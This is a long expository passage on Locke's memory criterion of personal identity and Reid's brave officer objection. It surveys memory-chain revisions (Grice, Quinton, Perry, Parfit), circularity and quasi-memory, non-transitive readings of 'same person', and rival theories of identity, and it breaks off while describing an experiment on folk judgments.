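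Gordon-Roth includes experiences that God could bring back to consciousness, even when illness or old age has destroyed the memory of them for good, as Locke knew could happen. A scent or a song can bring back something we have not thought about for years, and an omnipotent God could do the same for anything that was ever part of a person's conscious life. Locke's wording in section 26 fits this suggestion, since his example of an unjust punishment is for an act of which the man "could be made to have no consciousness at all".

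If we count God's help, however, the general *can* remember the flogging. Gordon-Roth's reply then depends on denying that Reid's case is possible, since nobody could "absolutely" lose a memory that belonged to his own consciousness. It no longer needs to deny that a person must be able to remember what he did. This is consistent, but the ability to remember then cannot explain why the general is the same person as the boy. God could also give the general a vivid impression of crossing the Rubicon with Caesar's army. That memory can be false, and his memory of the flogging true, only if there is already a fact about which event belongs to his consciousness.

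The reading also makes Locke's answer oddly roundabout. The objector describes forgetting "some parts of my life", which happens to everyone. If Locke thought that a person survives this, he could simply have said so.

### What I cannot recollect

Locke's most direct statement that memory is necessary is his remark in section 24 that whatever he "cannot recollect" does not belong to him.

Gordon-Roth reads this as a claim about souls. Locke has just compared a soul that no longer shares my consciousness to a severed hand, whose heat and cold I no longer feel. What the soul does after the separation is no concern of mine, and I cannot recollect it because it was never part of my consciousness. On this reading, the separation comes first and explains the failure of memory, but the general has not been separated from the boy in this way.

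The context supports Gordon-Roth's reading, but Locke's wording does not. He writes "whatsoever any substance has thought or done", which covers more than detached souls, and he applies the claim even where "a part of me thought or did it". He also gives the lack of recollection as his reason for saying that the act is not mine, whereas Gordon-Roth treats it as a result.

Weinberg considers the day-man and the night-man of section 23 perhaps the hardest case for her interpretation. Locke adds that if ordinary intervals of memory and forgetfulness alternated regularly by day and night, there would be "two persons with the same immaterial spirit". Weinberg again answers that Locke is concentrating on first-personal awareness. But he is counting persons, and alternating memory and forgetfulness alone are enough for him to count two.

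The defenders have shown that Locke often wrote of a self that outlasts its moments of awareness and that his views on divine judgment require one, but not that he consistently distinguished this self from what a person can remember. Other readers take the awkward passages literally and conclude that Locke never meant his relation between persons to be transitive.

### What makes a consciousness continue

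If Locke did mean a lasting consciousness, we can ask what makes the general's consciousness the same as the boy's, given that the general will never recall the flogging. Michael Ayers (1998), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, complains that Locke leaves us wondering how a mere fit between present consciousness and past actions could amount to continuous existence. If the only answer is that the general and the boy are the same person, the theory has not explained what makes them the same person.

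Locke rules out the most obvious alternative to memory, that the same soul continues. In a second defence against Reid, Freitas proposes the body instead, so that the person remains the same as long as the man does. This makes the general the same person as the boy, but it abandons the distinction between man and person that Locke relied on in section 20.

Perhaps a consciousness continues as an unbroken stream of awareness. Weinberg describes a version of this idea that J. L. Mackie considered. Each "now" we experience lasts a short time and overlaps with the next, so the experiences of a waking day form a continuous series. The series stops in dreamless sleep, and Mackie had to use memory to bridge the gap, so memory is again part of what makes someone the same person.

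Weinberg answers that consciousness depends on an underlying constitution whose nature we do not know. This constitution would give a person the power to be conscious even while he is not exercising that power. Interpreters disagree about whether Locke would accept such a dormant consciousness. Boeker (2021), in *Locke on Persons and Personal Identity*, thinks Locke would say that a patient in a coma is the same human being as before but not the same person.

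Weinberg defends our ignorance about consciousness by returning to the comparison with life. Locke did not claim to know how life works, yet he was sure that animals stay alive while their matter changes. But he could say that a living thing takes in nourishment and distributes it to its parts. With that description, we can distinguish a continuing life from a new one without knowing the underlying mechanism. Neither Locke nor Weinberg gives a comparable description of what a consciousness does to remain the same through permanent forgetting.

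Locke's argument against souls can also be made against the unknown constitution. Suppose a man today has the constitution that underlay Nestor's consciousness, but can recall nothing of Troy. Everything Locke said about the man with Nestor's soul seems to apply to him. Weinberg raises this worry and replies that Locke objected only to letting substance decide whether someone is the same person. But one of his reasons, in section 23, was that the self "cannot be sure of" its substance, and it can be no surer of an unknown constitution.

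According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity*, Kenneth Winkler draws attention to Leibniz's belief that every thought leaves some trace, however confused, in the thoughts that follow. The flogging might still affect how the general feels about schoolmasters, though he could not say why. Such traces could connect him with the boy even though he has forgotten the flogging. But a schoolmaster's thoughts also leave traces in his pupils, so a defender of this view would have to say which traces count towards personal identity without assuming that they lie within one mind.

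Gideon Yaffe explains sameness of consciousness in moral terms. According to Weinberg, he holds that a later person has the same consciousness as an earlier one if the earlier one's actions could bring the later one deserved pleasure or pain. Locke seems to explain desert by identity instead, since he says in section 18 that the justice of reward and punishment is founded on personal identity. Desert is also not obviously transitive. The officer might deserve punishment for what he did as a boy, and the general for what he did as an officer, without the general deserving anything for robbing the orchard as a boy.

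Winkler's own interpretation, from 1991, begins with the acts that a person takes to be his own. He holds that the self has "a certain authority over its own constitution", although nobody can disown a crime at will, because people have to accept what their consciousness reveals to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes him as saying that the transitivity of identity sets a "severe limit" on this authority. The general is conscious of capturing the standard as his own act, but he is not conscious of the flogging as something that happened to him. But if he is the officer, and the officer is the boy, then the flogging did happen to him.

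So the general's present consciousness cannot settle by itself what belongs to him, because what the officer could remember also matters, even after the general has forgotten it. Once Winkler's reader grants this, he can explain that the general is the boy because the general remembers being an officer who remembered being the boy. He doesn't need a further lasting consciousness behind their memories.

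## The reply that a chain of memories is enough

The general has forgotten the boy, but he remembers the officer, and the officer remembered the boy. Most of Locke's sympathisers hold that this *memory chain* is enough to make the general the same person as the boy. A memory chain is a series of person-stages in which each neighbouring pair has a direct memory link. Noonan (2003), in *Personal Identity*, grants that the objections of Butler and Reid succeed against Locke's theory as he stated it, but adds that they "do not go deep", because Locke's followers can easily revise the theory.

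The revision replaces the ninth step of Reid's argument, which was that a later person is not an earlier one if the later person cannot remember what the earlier one experienced or did. Under the revised step, they are different persons if no memory chain connects them. A chain connects the general with the boy, so it no longer follows that the general is not the boy. The revision does not change the other half of Reid's argument, which concludes that the general is the boy.

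The links in a chain can concern different events. The general's memory of taking the standard links him to the officer, and the officer's memory of being flogged links him to the boy. The general doesn't have to remember the officer thinking about the flogging, and may know nothing about it.

### Parents and ancestors

Logicians have a general method for turning a relation that is not transitive into one that is. "Parent" is not transitive, because if Ann is Beth's parent and Beth is Carl's parent, Ann is Carl's grandparent. But "ancestor", which covers one or more steps from parent to child, is transitive, so Ann is Carl's ancestor.

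The *ancestral* of a relation *R* is to *R* what "ancestor" is to "parent". That is, *x* bears the ancestral of *R* to *y* if and only if a finite series of one or more steps leads from *x* to *y*, and each member of the series bears *R* to the next.

The ancestral of a relation *R* is always transitive, even when *R* is not. Suppose that *x* bears the ancestral of *R* to *y*, and *y* bears it to *z*. Then there is a series of *m* steps of *R* from *x* to *y*, and another of *n* steps from *y* to *z*. Joining the two gives a series of *m* + *n* steps of *R* from *x* to *z*, so *x* bears the ancestral of *R* to *z*.

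Identity is also symmetric and reflexive, and "ancestor" is neither. Defenders of the chain can adjust the links to fix this. If two stages count as linked when either remembers the other's experiences, we can follow any chain in both directions, so the ancestral is symmetric. If every stage also counts as linked to itself, the ancestral is reflexive. It then has all the formal properties that a criterion of identity needs.

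The ancestral is also the smallest repair that would work. Locke's followers hold that a direct memory is sufficient for being the same person, and that "same person" is transitive. If both claims are true, each link in a chain of memories joins stages of the same person, so by transitivity the two ends are stages of the same person too. Anyone who accepts both claims must therefore accept that a chain is sufficient. Reid accepted both, so he would have agreed that a chain of genuine memories is sufficient for there being one person, but he denied that it is necessary and that being one person consists in it.

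### An example with seven stages

An example is a woman considered at seven stages of her life, one in each of seven years. At each stage, she can remember something from the two stages before it, but nothing earlier.

| Stage | Stages it remembers | Earlier stages it reaches only by a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 2, 1 | none |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4, 3 | 2, 1 |
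| 6 | 5, 4 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 7 | 6, 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

Stage 7 has no direct memory link to stage 1. But memory links stage 7 to stage 5, stage 5 to stage 3, and stage 3 to stage 1, so the chain 7–5–3–1 connects them. The original memory criterion implies that the woman in year 7 both is and is not the woman in year 1, while the revised criterion implies only that she is.

Of the 21 pairs of stages, 11 have a direct link and 10 are joined only by chains. Thirteen routes lead from stage 7 back to stage 1 in steps of one or two years, for example 7–6–4–2–1. The woman's identity therefore doesn't depend on any one memory. A real life, with thousands of memories from one day to the next, has an enormous number of such routes.

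### Grice, Quinton and Perry

The Oxford philosopher Paul Grice worked out the first modern theory of this kind. In *Personal Identity* (1941), he asked whether we need a "pure ego", a self over and above its experiences, and defended the alternative that a self is a "logical construction". He meant that we can replace statements about a self with statements about experiences and the relations between them.

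Grice explained personal identity in terms of *total temporary states*. The Grice Club's *Locke and Grice on 'self'* (2020) quotes him as defining such a state by "all the experiences any one person is having at a given time". If you are listening to the rain, feeling an itch in your ankle and wondering about lunch, those experiences make up your total temporary state. Grice first proposed that a series of these states belongs to one person if each contains a memory of some experience in the state before it.

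Requiring a chain of actual memories answers Reid's objection but is too strict. Someone with a bad toothache may not be remembering anything, yet she still exists. As Francescotti (2010) points out in *Psychological Continuity and the Necessity of Identity*, we often recollect no part of our past, so the theory has to count the memories a person would have under suitable conditions. The woman with toothache would remember her journey to the surgery if the receptionist asked about it. The original memory criterion also needed this sense of "can remember".

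Grice's later version also loosened the links by letting a state qualify if it would contain a memory of some earlier state, or if some later state would contain a memory of it. This condition alone would allow a single series to combine your states with your neighbour's, since each of your states would still be linked to another of yours, and each of your neighbour's to another of your neighbour's. Grice therefore required that no group of states in the series be independent of all the rest, so a chain has to connect any two states of the same person.

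Anthony Quinton developed a similar theory in his 1962 paper "The Soul". According to the lecture notes *Quinton on the Soul and Personal Identity*, Quinton's soul is "a series of mental states connected by continuity of character and memory". It is not an immaterial substance. Each phase includes some memories of the phase before and resembles it in character. Two distant phases belong to the same soul if a continuous series of such phases connects them, even if the later phase includes no memories of the earlier one and its character is quite different. For example, a timid boy can become a bold general and keep the same soul if the change is gradual.

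Quinton's theory is more demanding because it requires continuity of character as well as memory. Taken strictly, it implies that a person would cease to exist if a head injury changed her character overnight, even if she woke up remembering everything about the day before. A philosopher who wants only to answer Reid doesn't need the requirement about character, since the chain of memories alone would connect the general with the boy.

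John Perry, who reprinted Grice's and Quinton's papers in a 1975 anthology, restated the theory as an account of what makes person-stages parts of one person. This distinguishes belonging to the same person from being the same stage. Two stretches of road may be two hundred miles apart and have no tarmac in common, yet belong to one road because other stretches join them. On this account, the general's stage and the boy's stage are likewise different stages that can belong to one person. The relation of belonging to the same person has to be transitive, and a relation built out of chains is transitive. Francescotti credits Perry with noticing that Grice's later version, which allows links to earlier or later states, also covers a senile general who remembers his boyhood but not his years as an officer.

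### Parfit's connectedness and continuity

Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, gave the best-known version of the theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He starts from memory. On almost every day of the last twenty years, he says, most adults remembered some of their experiences of the day before. So an overlapping chain of memories leads back twenty years, even for someone who now remembers nothing from that time.

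Parfit then adds other links. One holds between an intention and the act that carries it out. If you decide on Monday to write to your sister and you write to her on Tuesday, the decision connects you on Tuesday with yourself on Monday. Others hold when a belief, a desire or any other psychological feature persists. He defines two relations in terms of these links:

- *Psychological connectedness* holds between two person-stages when direct links of these kinds join them.
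- *Psychological continuity* holds between two person-stages when a chain leads from one to the other and each stage in it has enough direct links with the next.

Connectedness comes in degrees, because there may be several thousand connections between you today and you yesterday, or only one. Parfit thinks one would not be enough to make you the same person. He is stricter than Locke, who thought a man conscious of a single action of Nestor's would be the same person as Nestor. Parfit says there is enough connectedness, which he calls *strong connectedness*, if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. If nearly everybody has at least 2,000 connections from one day to the next, then 1,000 are enough.

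Parfit claims only that half the usual number is enough, not that it is the exact minimum. He thinks no precise definition of "enough" would be plausible for something that comes in degrees. His rule leaves open what to say about someone who keeps a third.

Strong connectedness is not transitive. Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before, and on that day to himself the day before that, but he had few memories of any day twenty years earlier. He concludes that strong connectedness cannot be the criterion of identity, because identity is transitive and its criterion must be too. Continuity is transitive because it is the ancestral of strong connectedness, so the proof about *m* + *n* steps applies to it.

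The definitions can be applied to Berkeley's case of gradual loss, in which A and B share half of their 100 ideas, as do B and C, but A and C share none. Suppose that A, B and C are a day apart, that the shared ideas are genuine psychological connections, and that 100 connections a day is the normal number. Then B is strongly connected with A, and C with B, though only just. C has no connection with A, but is continuous with A, and so is the same person. Alciphron was wrong to say that a total change is inconsistent with personal identity however it comes about. He should have said this only of a total change that happens in one step. He would still have reached the same verdict on the man who suddenly forgets his whole life, and Euphranor could not have derived a contradiction from the revised claim.

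Parfit's full criterion also requires that the continuity have the right kind of cause and that it not have branched. The second condition is meant for cases in which one person divides into two.

### What the chain explains

Ordinary forgetting was a problem for Locke's original criterion even apart from Reid's contradiction. Butler complained that on Locke's view a person has not done "one action, but what he can remember". Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, but nobody would infer that someone else had put it on. The chain theory can accommodate this lost memory because Parfit at his desk remembered something of breakfast, and at breakfast he remembered getting dressed.

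Reid's objection about dreamless sleep is just as easy to answer, because a chain doesn't need a link at every moment. The woman who wakes up remembers going to bed, and this memory joins the stages on either side of the night. Similarly, a cricket match that stops overnight is still one match, because the second day's play continues from where the first day's play ended.

Reid would have said that a person is not like a cricket match, because identity in the strict sense requires uninterrupted existence. Parfit's example of a gold watch makes this requirement look doubtful even for solid objects. The watch lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month before he puts it together again. On one view, no watch existed during that month, yet the owner gets back the same watch he was given as a boy. If this view is coherent, Reid needs an argument for the requirement, which he treated as evident.

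Infancy is a harder case, because if a baby remembers none of its experiences the next day, a chain made only of memories cannot reach back to it. Parfit's other links reach further, since a baby's likes and habits persist from day to day, but no psychological link reaches an embryo. Francescotti explains that Eric Olson distinguishes the question of what makes someone the same *person* from the question of what makes something the same *individual*. Defenders of the chain theory can say that it answers only the question about persons, and that an embryo is not yet a person, so the problem does not arise. If the theory is meant to answer the question about individuals, it implies that none of us was ever an embryo. Many people find that incredible, and it is a reason to think that we are human animals.

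However, the theory keeps most of what attracted people to Locke. Noonan argues that the revision suits Locke's own motives. It neither requires nor rules out an immaterial soul, and it allows for resurrection if the resurrected person's memories continue the chain. It also still counts a direct memory as sufficient, so people can know from their own point of view who they were. This last advantage is slightly smaller than before, because the general can know by memory that he was the officer but has to ask someone or check the school's records to find out whether he was the boy.

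Whether a person could change bodies on this theory depends on what Parfit calls the right kind of cause. On the *narrow* version of his criterion, psychological continuity must have its normal cause, and part of the normal cause of memory is the continued existence of the brain. Locke's prince, whose consciousness enters the body of a cobbler, would then survive only if his brain went with it. On the *wide* version any reliable cause will do, and on the *widest* version any cause at all. A follower of Locke who thinks the prince survives in the cobbler's body even though his brain stayed behind must accept the wide or the widest version.

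Parfit defends the wider versions with the example of artificial eyes, which would send signals down the optic nerve in the same pattern as natural eyes. The resulting experiences would depend reliably on what was in front of the person, and would be just as good as sight for finding out about the world and enjoying it, even if we refused to call this "seeing" because the cause is abnormal. Parfit thinks that continuity with an abnormal cause is likewise as good as the ordinary kind, whether or not we call it identity. This is plausible if the cause is reliable, but less so if it is lucky, such as a machine that usually produces gibberish and happens once to get everything right.

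### The charge of circularity

Butler objected that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity". Noonan takes him to mean only that knowing a fact cannot make it a fact, which is also Reid's point when he compares memory to testimony.

Noonan answers with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. Two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel. This explanation of sameness of direction is not circular, because we can find out whether lines are parallel without already having the idea of a direction. Locke's definition has the same form. He uses a relation between thinking substances, consciousness of the same actions, to define when they think in the same person. The chain theory does this with person-stages. Frege's definition works because parallelism is transitive and symmetric, and every line counts as parallel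 to itself. This indicates that any definition of this form needs a relation with these properties. Direct memory does not have all of them, but a chain with two-way links can.

Later philosophers found a more troublesome objection in Butler's words. In old age George IV seemed to remember leading his troops at Waterloo, but he had not been there. The obvious explanation for why he did not really remember it is that he was not the person who did it. But then "really remembering" an act already includes being the person who did it, so a theory that explains identity by memory is circular. Making the chain longer does not help, because every link has to be a genuine memory. *Circularity objection* (1999), a page of course notes from Pomona College, gives a defender of Locke the options of denying that the circularity is a defect or defining memory without mentioning persons.

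Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, defines *quasi-memory*. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody had it, and her apparent memory depends on it in the way that memories usually depend on experiences. The definition does not require that she had the experience herself. Ordinary memory is the special case in which she did. A theory that builds its chains out of quasi-memories therefore does not use identity to explain identity.

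The causal condition excludes George IV, because his impression did not come from anybody's experience of leading that charge. Parfit adds a case in which someone seems to remember his own experience but does not. A climber falls and is knocked unconscious. His companion later tells him what the companion shouted just before the fall, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but people never remember their last few experiences before such a blow, and he has the impression only because his companion told him. So being the same person is not enough to make an apparent memory real. The definition of memory needs a causal condition in any case, and once it has one, there is less need for it to require identity as well.

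Shoemaker also describes how we could establish the causal connection before settling the question of identity. Surgeons put Brown's brain into Robinson's body, and the patient, whom Shoemaker calls Brownson, wakes up describing Brown's life. Because Brownson has Brown's brain, we have good reason to think that if Brown had lived differently, Brownson would now seem to remember different things. We can then use this connection as a reason for concluding that Brownson is Brown.

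According to Clare Batty's handout on Parfit, Marya Schechtman questions whether quasi-memory can do without the idea of a continuing person. The worry is reasonable, because much of what we remember concerns people and places that we know as *ours*. A man who remembers his father teaching him to swim remembers the person in the water as his father, without having to work out the relationship. It is not obvious that someone could have that memory without taking himself to be the child. But this is a doubt about what such memories would be like, and it would not by itself make the definition circular again.

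Grice's definition of a total temporary state also contains a smaller circularity, since it refers to all the experiences that *one person* is having at a time. *The Self and Consciousness* raises the question of what distinguishes the simultaneous experiences of one person from those of several. The chain theory assumes that we can tell which experiences belong together at a moment, such as the sound of the rain and the itch in your ankle. It was meant to explain only how momentary states belong together over time.

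### Answering for forgotten acts

Another objection is that the chain theory preserves Locke's account of identity but loses his reason for it. Locke tied personal identity to responsibility for actions, and he thought people should answer for what they can be conscious of having done. On the chain theory, the general is the same person as the boy, so if justice follows identity, he is answerable for robbing the orchard even though he cannot remember doing it.

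Noonan thinks the revision has an advantage because it would get Locke out of "his difficulties with drunks and madmen". But Locke cited the law's refusal to punish the sober man for what the madman did as support for his theory, so he did not regard all of these as difficulties.

The complaint is stronger because the links in a chain concern different events. Locke's theory connects a person to his crime through his awareness of the crime itself. On the chain theory, the general is connected to the theft because he remembers capturing a flag, and the man who captured the flag remembered being flogged. The general need not remember anything about the orchard. A critic can fairly ask why remembering the capture of a flag should make him responsible for stealing apples.

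Parfit separates the question of guilt from the question of identity. He can understand our reluctance to punish people for crimes they do not remember, but he thinks Locke's claim is plainly false as an account of what it takes for a person to go on existing. Identity might be necessary for guilt without being enough for it. We excuse people who were very young when they committed a crime, for example, but we do not say that somebody else committed it.

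Some obligations also seem not to depend on memory. A man who has forgotten a loan still owes the money. A woman who learns from her friends that she drank too much and insulted her host the night before has a reason to apologise that her friends do not have. Shoemaker observes that remorse and one central kind of pride are appropriate only for acts done by the person who feels them. So if the woman's remorse is appropriate, she is the person who gave the insult, even though she cannot remember it. Locke would have to say that the insult was given by the same woman but a different person.

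A defender of chains can keep part of Locke's view of responsibility by letting blame depend on connectedness instead of continuity. Parfit considers connectedness the more important of the two, in theory and in practice. The general retains very few of the boy's memories, intentions and desires. He might therefore deserve less blame for the theft than the officer did, and the officer less than the boy, although all three are the same person. People treat old offences much like this.

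Locke, however, held that the justice of reward and punishment is founded on personal identity. This proposal founds it instead on direct memory, which fades with time and is not transitive. A reader who thinks Locke meant what he said about justice will want "same person" to depend on direct memory too, even if personal identity is then not transitive.

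## Accepting that "same person" is not transitive

The sixth step of Reid's argument is that if the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, then the general is the boy. Someone who wants to keep direct memory as the test can reject this step. They can then hold, without contradiction, that the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy.

### The proof that identity is transitive

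The difficulty with this response is that transitivity follows from Leibniz's Law, a principle that few people would give up. According to this law, also known as the indiscernibility of identicals, if A and B are one and the same thing, whatever is true of A is true of B. For example, if the coach is the treasurer and the coach has a broken wrist, the treasurer has a broken wrist.

Suppose that A is B and B is C. Then it is true of B that A is identical with it. Since B is C, whatever is true of B is true of C, so A is identical with C too. In Reid's story, it is true of the officer that he is the boy. If the general is the officer, then it is also true of the general that he is the boy.

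The general has grey hair and the boy did not, but this change does not have to violate Leibniz's Law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two most popular explanations. One is that hair colour is relative to a time, so a single man lacks grey hair in 1720 and has it in 1770, and both facts are true of him throughout. The other is that he has different parts at different times, and only a late part has grey hair.

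Anyone who denies that "same person" is transitive must therefore either reject Leibniz's Law in its usual form or hold that "same person" expresses some relation other than identity. The second option conflicts with the standard view that "x and y are the same person" means that x and y are persons and x is y.

If "same person" is not transitive, it cannot simply mean agreement in certain respects, such as character and legal status. If A and B agree in every respect on a list, and B and C do too, then so do A and C, however short the list is. The relation must depend on something else, such as rough similarity or links like memories.

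### "Person" as a word for the courts

Locke calls "person" a "Forensick Term", a legal term that assigns actions and their merit to intelligent agents. In *Locke on Personal Identity* (2014), Galen Strawson reads Locke's theory as primarily a theory of moral and legal responsibility. He thinks Locke uses "conscious" in a special sense, in which you can be conscious only of what is your own. On his reading, the actions and the portions of matter or soul of which you are conscious literally make up the person you are.

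On this reading, the theft is part of the person the officer is, but no longer part of the person the general is, because the general has lost all consciousness of it. Strawson can therefore accept that the general is not the person who was flogged. "Person" refers to what someone is answerable for now, and the general is not answerable for robbing the orchard.

Locke's example of the waking and sleeping Socrates, which is about who may justly be punished for an act, supports this. Locke writes that if the two do not share a consciousness, punishing the waking Socrates for what the sleeping one thought would be like punishing a man for what his twin did.

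The reading is clearest if we consider one act at a time. The boy and the officer are both answerable for the theft, but the general is not. The officer and the general are both answerable for what the officer did in taking the standard, but the boy is not. These claims are consistent, and the problem arises only when we leave out the act and call two stages "the same person". Similarly, someone can belong to a choir with one neighbour and a tennis club with another, though the two neighbours have no club in common. Reid's argument would then depend on an ambiguity, because "the general is the officer" concerns the capture of the standard and "the officer is the boy" concerns the theft.

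Edmund Law, who defended Locke in print in 1769, had already moved in this direction. Boeker describes how Law quoted Cicero, for whom a *persona* was a role or guise that a human being takes on. If a person is a role, there is less reason to expect "same person" to behave like "same thing". But Boeker objects that a role depends on the human being who plays it, whereas Locke thought a person could continue without the same human being. Strawson's version avoids part of this objection, since he counts the substance of which someone is conscious as part of the person.

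### The last judgment

Matthew Stuart also defends a non-transitive reading of Locke. Boeker agrees with Strawson and Stuart that Locke was mainly concerned with accountability. But she thinks a purely non-transitive reading conflicts with his belief in a just last judgment, because God might then judge one action more than once, overlook some actions altogether, or overlook actions that take a long time.

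The officer's story can illustrate all three risks. If God raised the officer and the general as two persons, both would be conscious of taking the standard, and God would judge that act twice. If he raised only the general, with only the general's memories, nobody would answer for robbing the orchard. If the boy had begun a fraud that the general completed sixty years later, and the general remembered only the second half, God would have no one to judge for the whole fraud.

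Defenders of Strawson's view could reply that God will restore the lost memories. The person at the judgment would then directly remember the orchard, the campaign and old age, so he would be the same person as the boy, the officer and the general, even though the general in his lifetime was not the same person as the boy. Transitivity would still fail, but harmlessly, because a single person would answer for everything the three did.

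However, this reply faces Weinberg's point that God must first know whose memories are whose. Something must already make the theft part of this man's past rather than another's, and an obvious candidate is a chain through the officer, which is transitive.

This is a reason to favour something like Boeker's position. She thinks Locke would probably have preferred a hybrid account with both transitive and non-transitive relations, because purely transitive readings leave out how a person's past appears from his own point of view. For example, a transitive relation might determine which acts belong to the life under judgment, while consciousness determined which of them he could recognise as his own. Boeker grants that we can only speculate about Locke's answer, since nobody raised the objection while he was alive.

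She also argues from Locke's religious writings that her interpretation leaves room for repentance. If desert followed a transitive relation, repenting would change nothing, since the penitent would still be the person who sinned. Making desert follow direct memory would be worse, because it would excuse a sinner who forgot his sin after never giving it a thought, but not a penitent who remembers his, perhaps better than anything else he has done.

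### Four theories of identity

Strawson and Stuart are interpreting Locke, but other philosophers have proposed general theories of identity that might allow "same person" to be non-transitive. A useful test of each theory is whether it implies that the general robbed the orchard.

Peter Geach, who defended relative identity, held that "the same" is an incomplete expression. *Identity and Cardinality* (Alston and Bennett, 1984) quotes him as writing that it "has no significance unless we say or mean 'the same X'". Things can then be the same X but different Ys. For example, an airline may count a woman who flies twice as two passengers, though she is one person. Geach gives up absolute identity, and with it the assumption that things that are the same X must share every property.

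A relativist about identity can say that the general is the same human being as the boy who robbed the orchard, but not the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Stuart among those who read Locke this way. But this does not yet answer Reid, because his two conflicting verdicts are both about whether the general is the same *person* as the boy, and Geach's relations of the form "same X" are still transitive. Relative identity blocks the proof of transitivity from Leibniz's Law, but a relativist who wants "same person" to be non-transitive has to argue for that separately.

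**Temporary identity.** André Gallois argued in *Occasions of Identity* (1998) that things can be identical at one time and distinct at another. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a dog, Oscar, who loses his tail. Before the loss, Oscar is distinct from the part of him that includes everything but the tail. On Gallois's view, the two become identical when the tail comes off.

Gallois's theory would allow Reid's story to involve two people, one who begins as the boy and another who ends as the general, who are identical during the campaign. The general did not rob the orchard, but he was once identical with someone who had. Identity at any one time is still transitive, but the theory gives up the permanence of identity and has to restrict Leibniz's Law. During the campaign, "he robbed an orchard" would be true of the officer considered as the grown-up boy and false of him considered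 as the future general, even though they are then one man.

The logician Graham Priest allows some sentences to be both true and false, and identity as he defines it is not transitive. According to Shores's (2018) notes on Priest's book *One*, two things are identical if, for every property, the statement that the first has it is materially equivalent to the statement that the second has it. In ordinary logic, two statements are materially equivalent if both are true or both are false. In Priest's logic, a statement that is both true and false is equivalent to one that is only true and to one that is only false, but those two are not equivalent to each other.

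Suppose "he robbed the orchard" is simply true of the boy, simply false of the general, and both true and false of the officer, and that they differ in no other way. Then the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy is not the general, because the boy robbed the orchard and the general did not. Priest keeps a version of Leibniz's Law, on which identical things have equivalent descriptions, but he gives up the inference from a description of one to the same description of the other.

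Priest developed this theory for other puzzles, and it fits Reid's badly. It would require that the officer both did and did not rob the orchard, even though he is the one person in the story who did it and remembers it. The theory would remove the contradiction about the general only by introducing one about the officer.

According to Theodore Sider's stage theory, names and pronouns usually refer to momentary stages. Strictly speaking, the general is one such stage and is not identical to any earlier boy. "He was a boy" can still be true of him, because it means that he has an earlier *counterpart*, a stage related to him in the right way, that is a boy. The counterpart relation need not be transitive, but it is not identity, which remains transitive and obeys Leibniz's Law without exception. Accepting this theory means giving up the belief that the people we talk about last longer than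 a moment.

If the counterpart relation is direct memory, the general did not rob the orchard, because none of his counterparts did. But the officer is the general's counterpart, and the boy is the officer's counterpart. So the general was once someone who had robbed an orchard, yet he never robbed one. Most people would reject that combination. A stage theorist can avoid it by using a chain of memories as the counterpart relation, so the theory allows a non-transitive answer but does not require one.

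The relation need not be symmetric either. Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, imagines a version of Walter Mitty, James Thurber's daydreamer, who spends his days in the suburbs dreaming of fighting crime and his nights actually fighting it. Nighttime Mitty remembers the days, but Daytime Mitty knows nothing of the nights. It might then be true at night that he was the man in the suburbs, but false by day that he was the crime-fighter.

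### Punishment, promises and counting

If forgetting an act makes you a different person from the one who did it, a thief could escape justice by taking a drug that erased his memory of the theft. A defender of direct memory can say that the thief is still answerable for taking the drug, but a drug could erase the memory of that too. Locke discusses a similar case in section 22, where he defends courts that punish a drunkard for acts he cannot remember, because the court can prove what the man did but he cannot prove that he has forgotten it. Locke thought that on the day of judgment nobody would have to answer for what he knows nothing of.

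That explains why a court might ignore a plea of forgetfulness, but it also implies that the court punishes the wrong person whenever the plea is true. Those who accept this implication tend to share Locke's view that only someone conscious of an act can justly suffer for it. Boeker points out that Locke's contemporaries William Molyneux and Leibniz thought differently about accountability. One can agree with Locke that it is persons who are accountable for acts and still deny that they must be conscious of those acts.

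Promises cause more trouble, because part of their purpose is to bind people who may forget. Consider a man with dementia who no longer remembers his wedding but does remember his fifties, when he could still recall it. If "same person" requires direct memory, he never made those vows. His wife would expect them to still bind him, and she could fairly say that she made hers with such a case in mind.

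A defender can reply that obligations often outlast the person who took them on. An estate owes a dead man's debts, and a new government is bound by its predecessor's treaties. The husband could likewise inherit the vows because he is the same human being. This reply is coherent and is the natural one for relative identity, but it makes the human being, rather than the person, bound by promises. Locke introduced "person" as the term for whoever is answerable for what was done.

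Counting persons is difficult for a more formal reason. A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive sorts things into separate groups, so if "same person" were such a relation, we could count persons by counting groups of stages. Without transitivity, the boy, the officer and the general do not fall into such groups. They cannot be one person, because the general is not the boy. They cannot be three, because the officer is the same person as each of the others. If they are two, either the officer belongs with only one of the others, though he is the same person as both, or he belongs to both persons at once, as in David Lewis's theory of overlapping persons.

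The usual reply is that we mostly count people at a single time. A census-taker who visited during the campaign would find one officer, and would not need to know how he was related to anyone earlier or later. But a historian who asks how many people have commanded the regiment since 1750 would need to know this kind of thing, as would a judge deciding how many defendants committed a series of crimes. A stage theorist can say that "person" in these questions refers to a whole series of stages, but direct memory does not determine where one series ends and the next begins.

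### How ordinary speakers judge

These drawbacks might look smaller if English speakers already treated "same person" as non-transitive, and several experiments seem to suggest that they do. The experiments all use cases in which one person apparently becomes two, because someone who identifies the original with both successors but regards the successors as different people violates transitivity.

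Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), gave such stories to Americans recruited online, in six experiments with 100 to 154 participants each. In the first, Derek steps into a teletransporter on Earth that records the state of his body. At the same moment, one figure steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife, and another steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. When participants were asked to choose the best description, 70 per cent said that Derek hugged both women. In another version, only the figure on Venus appeared, and Derek's mother hugged someone delivering her medication. There, 86 per cent said that Derek hugged his wife and someone else hugged his mother.

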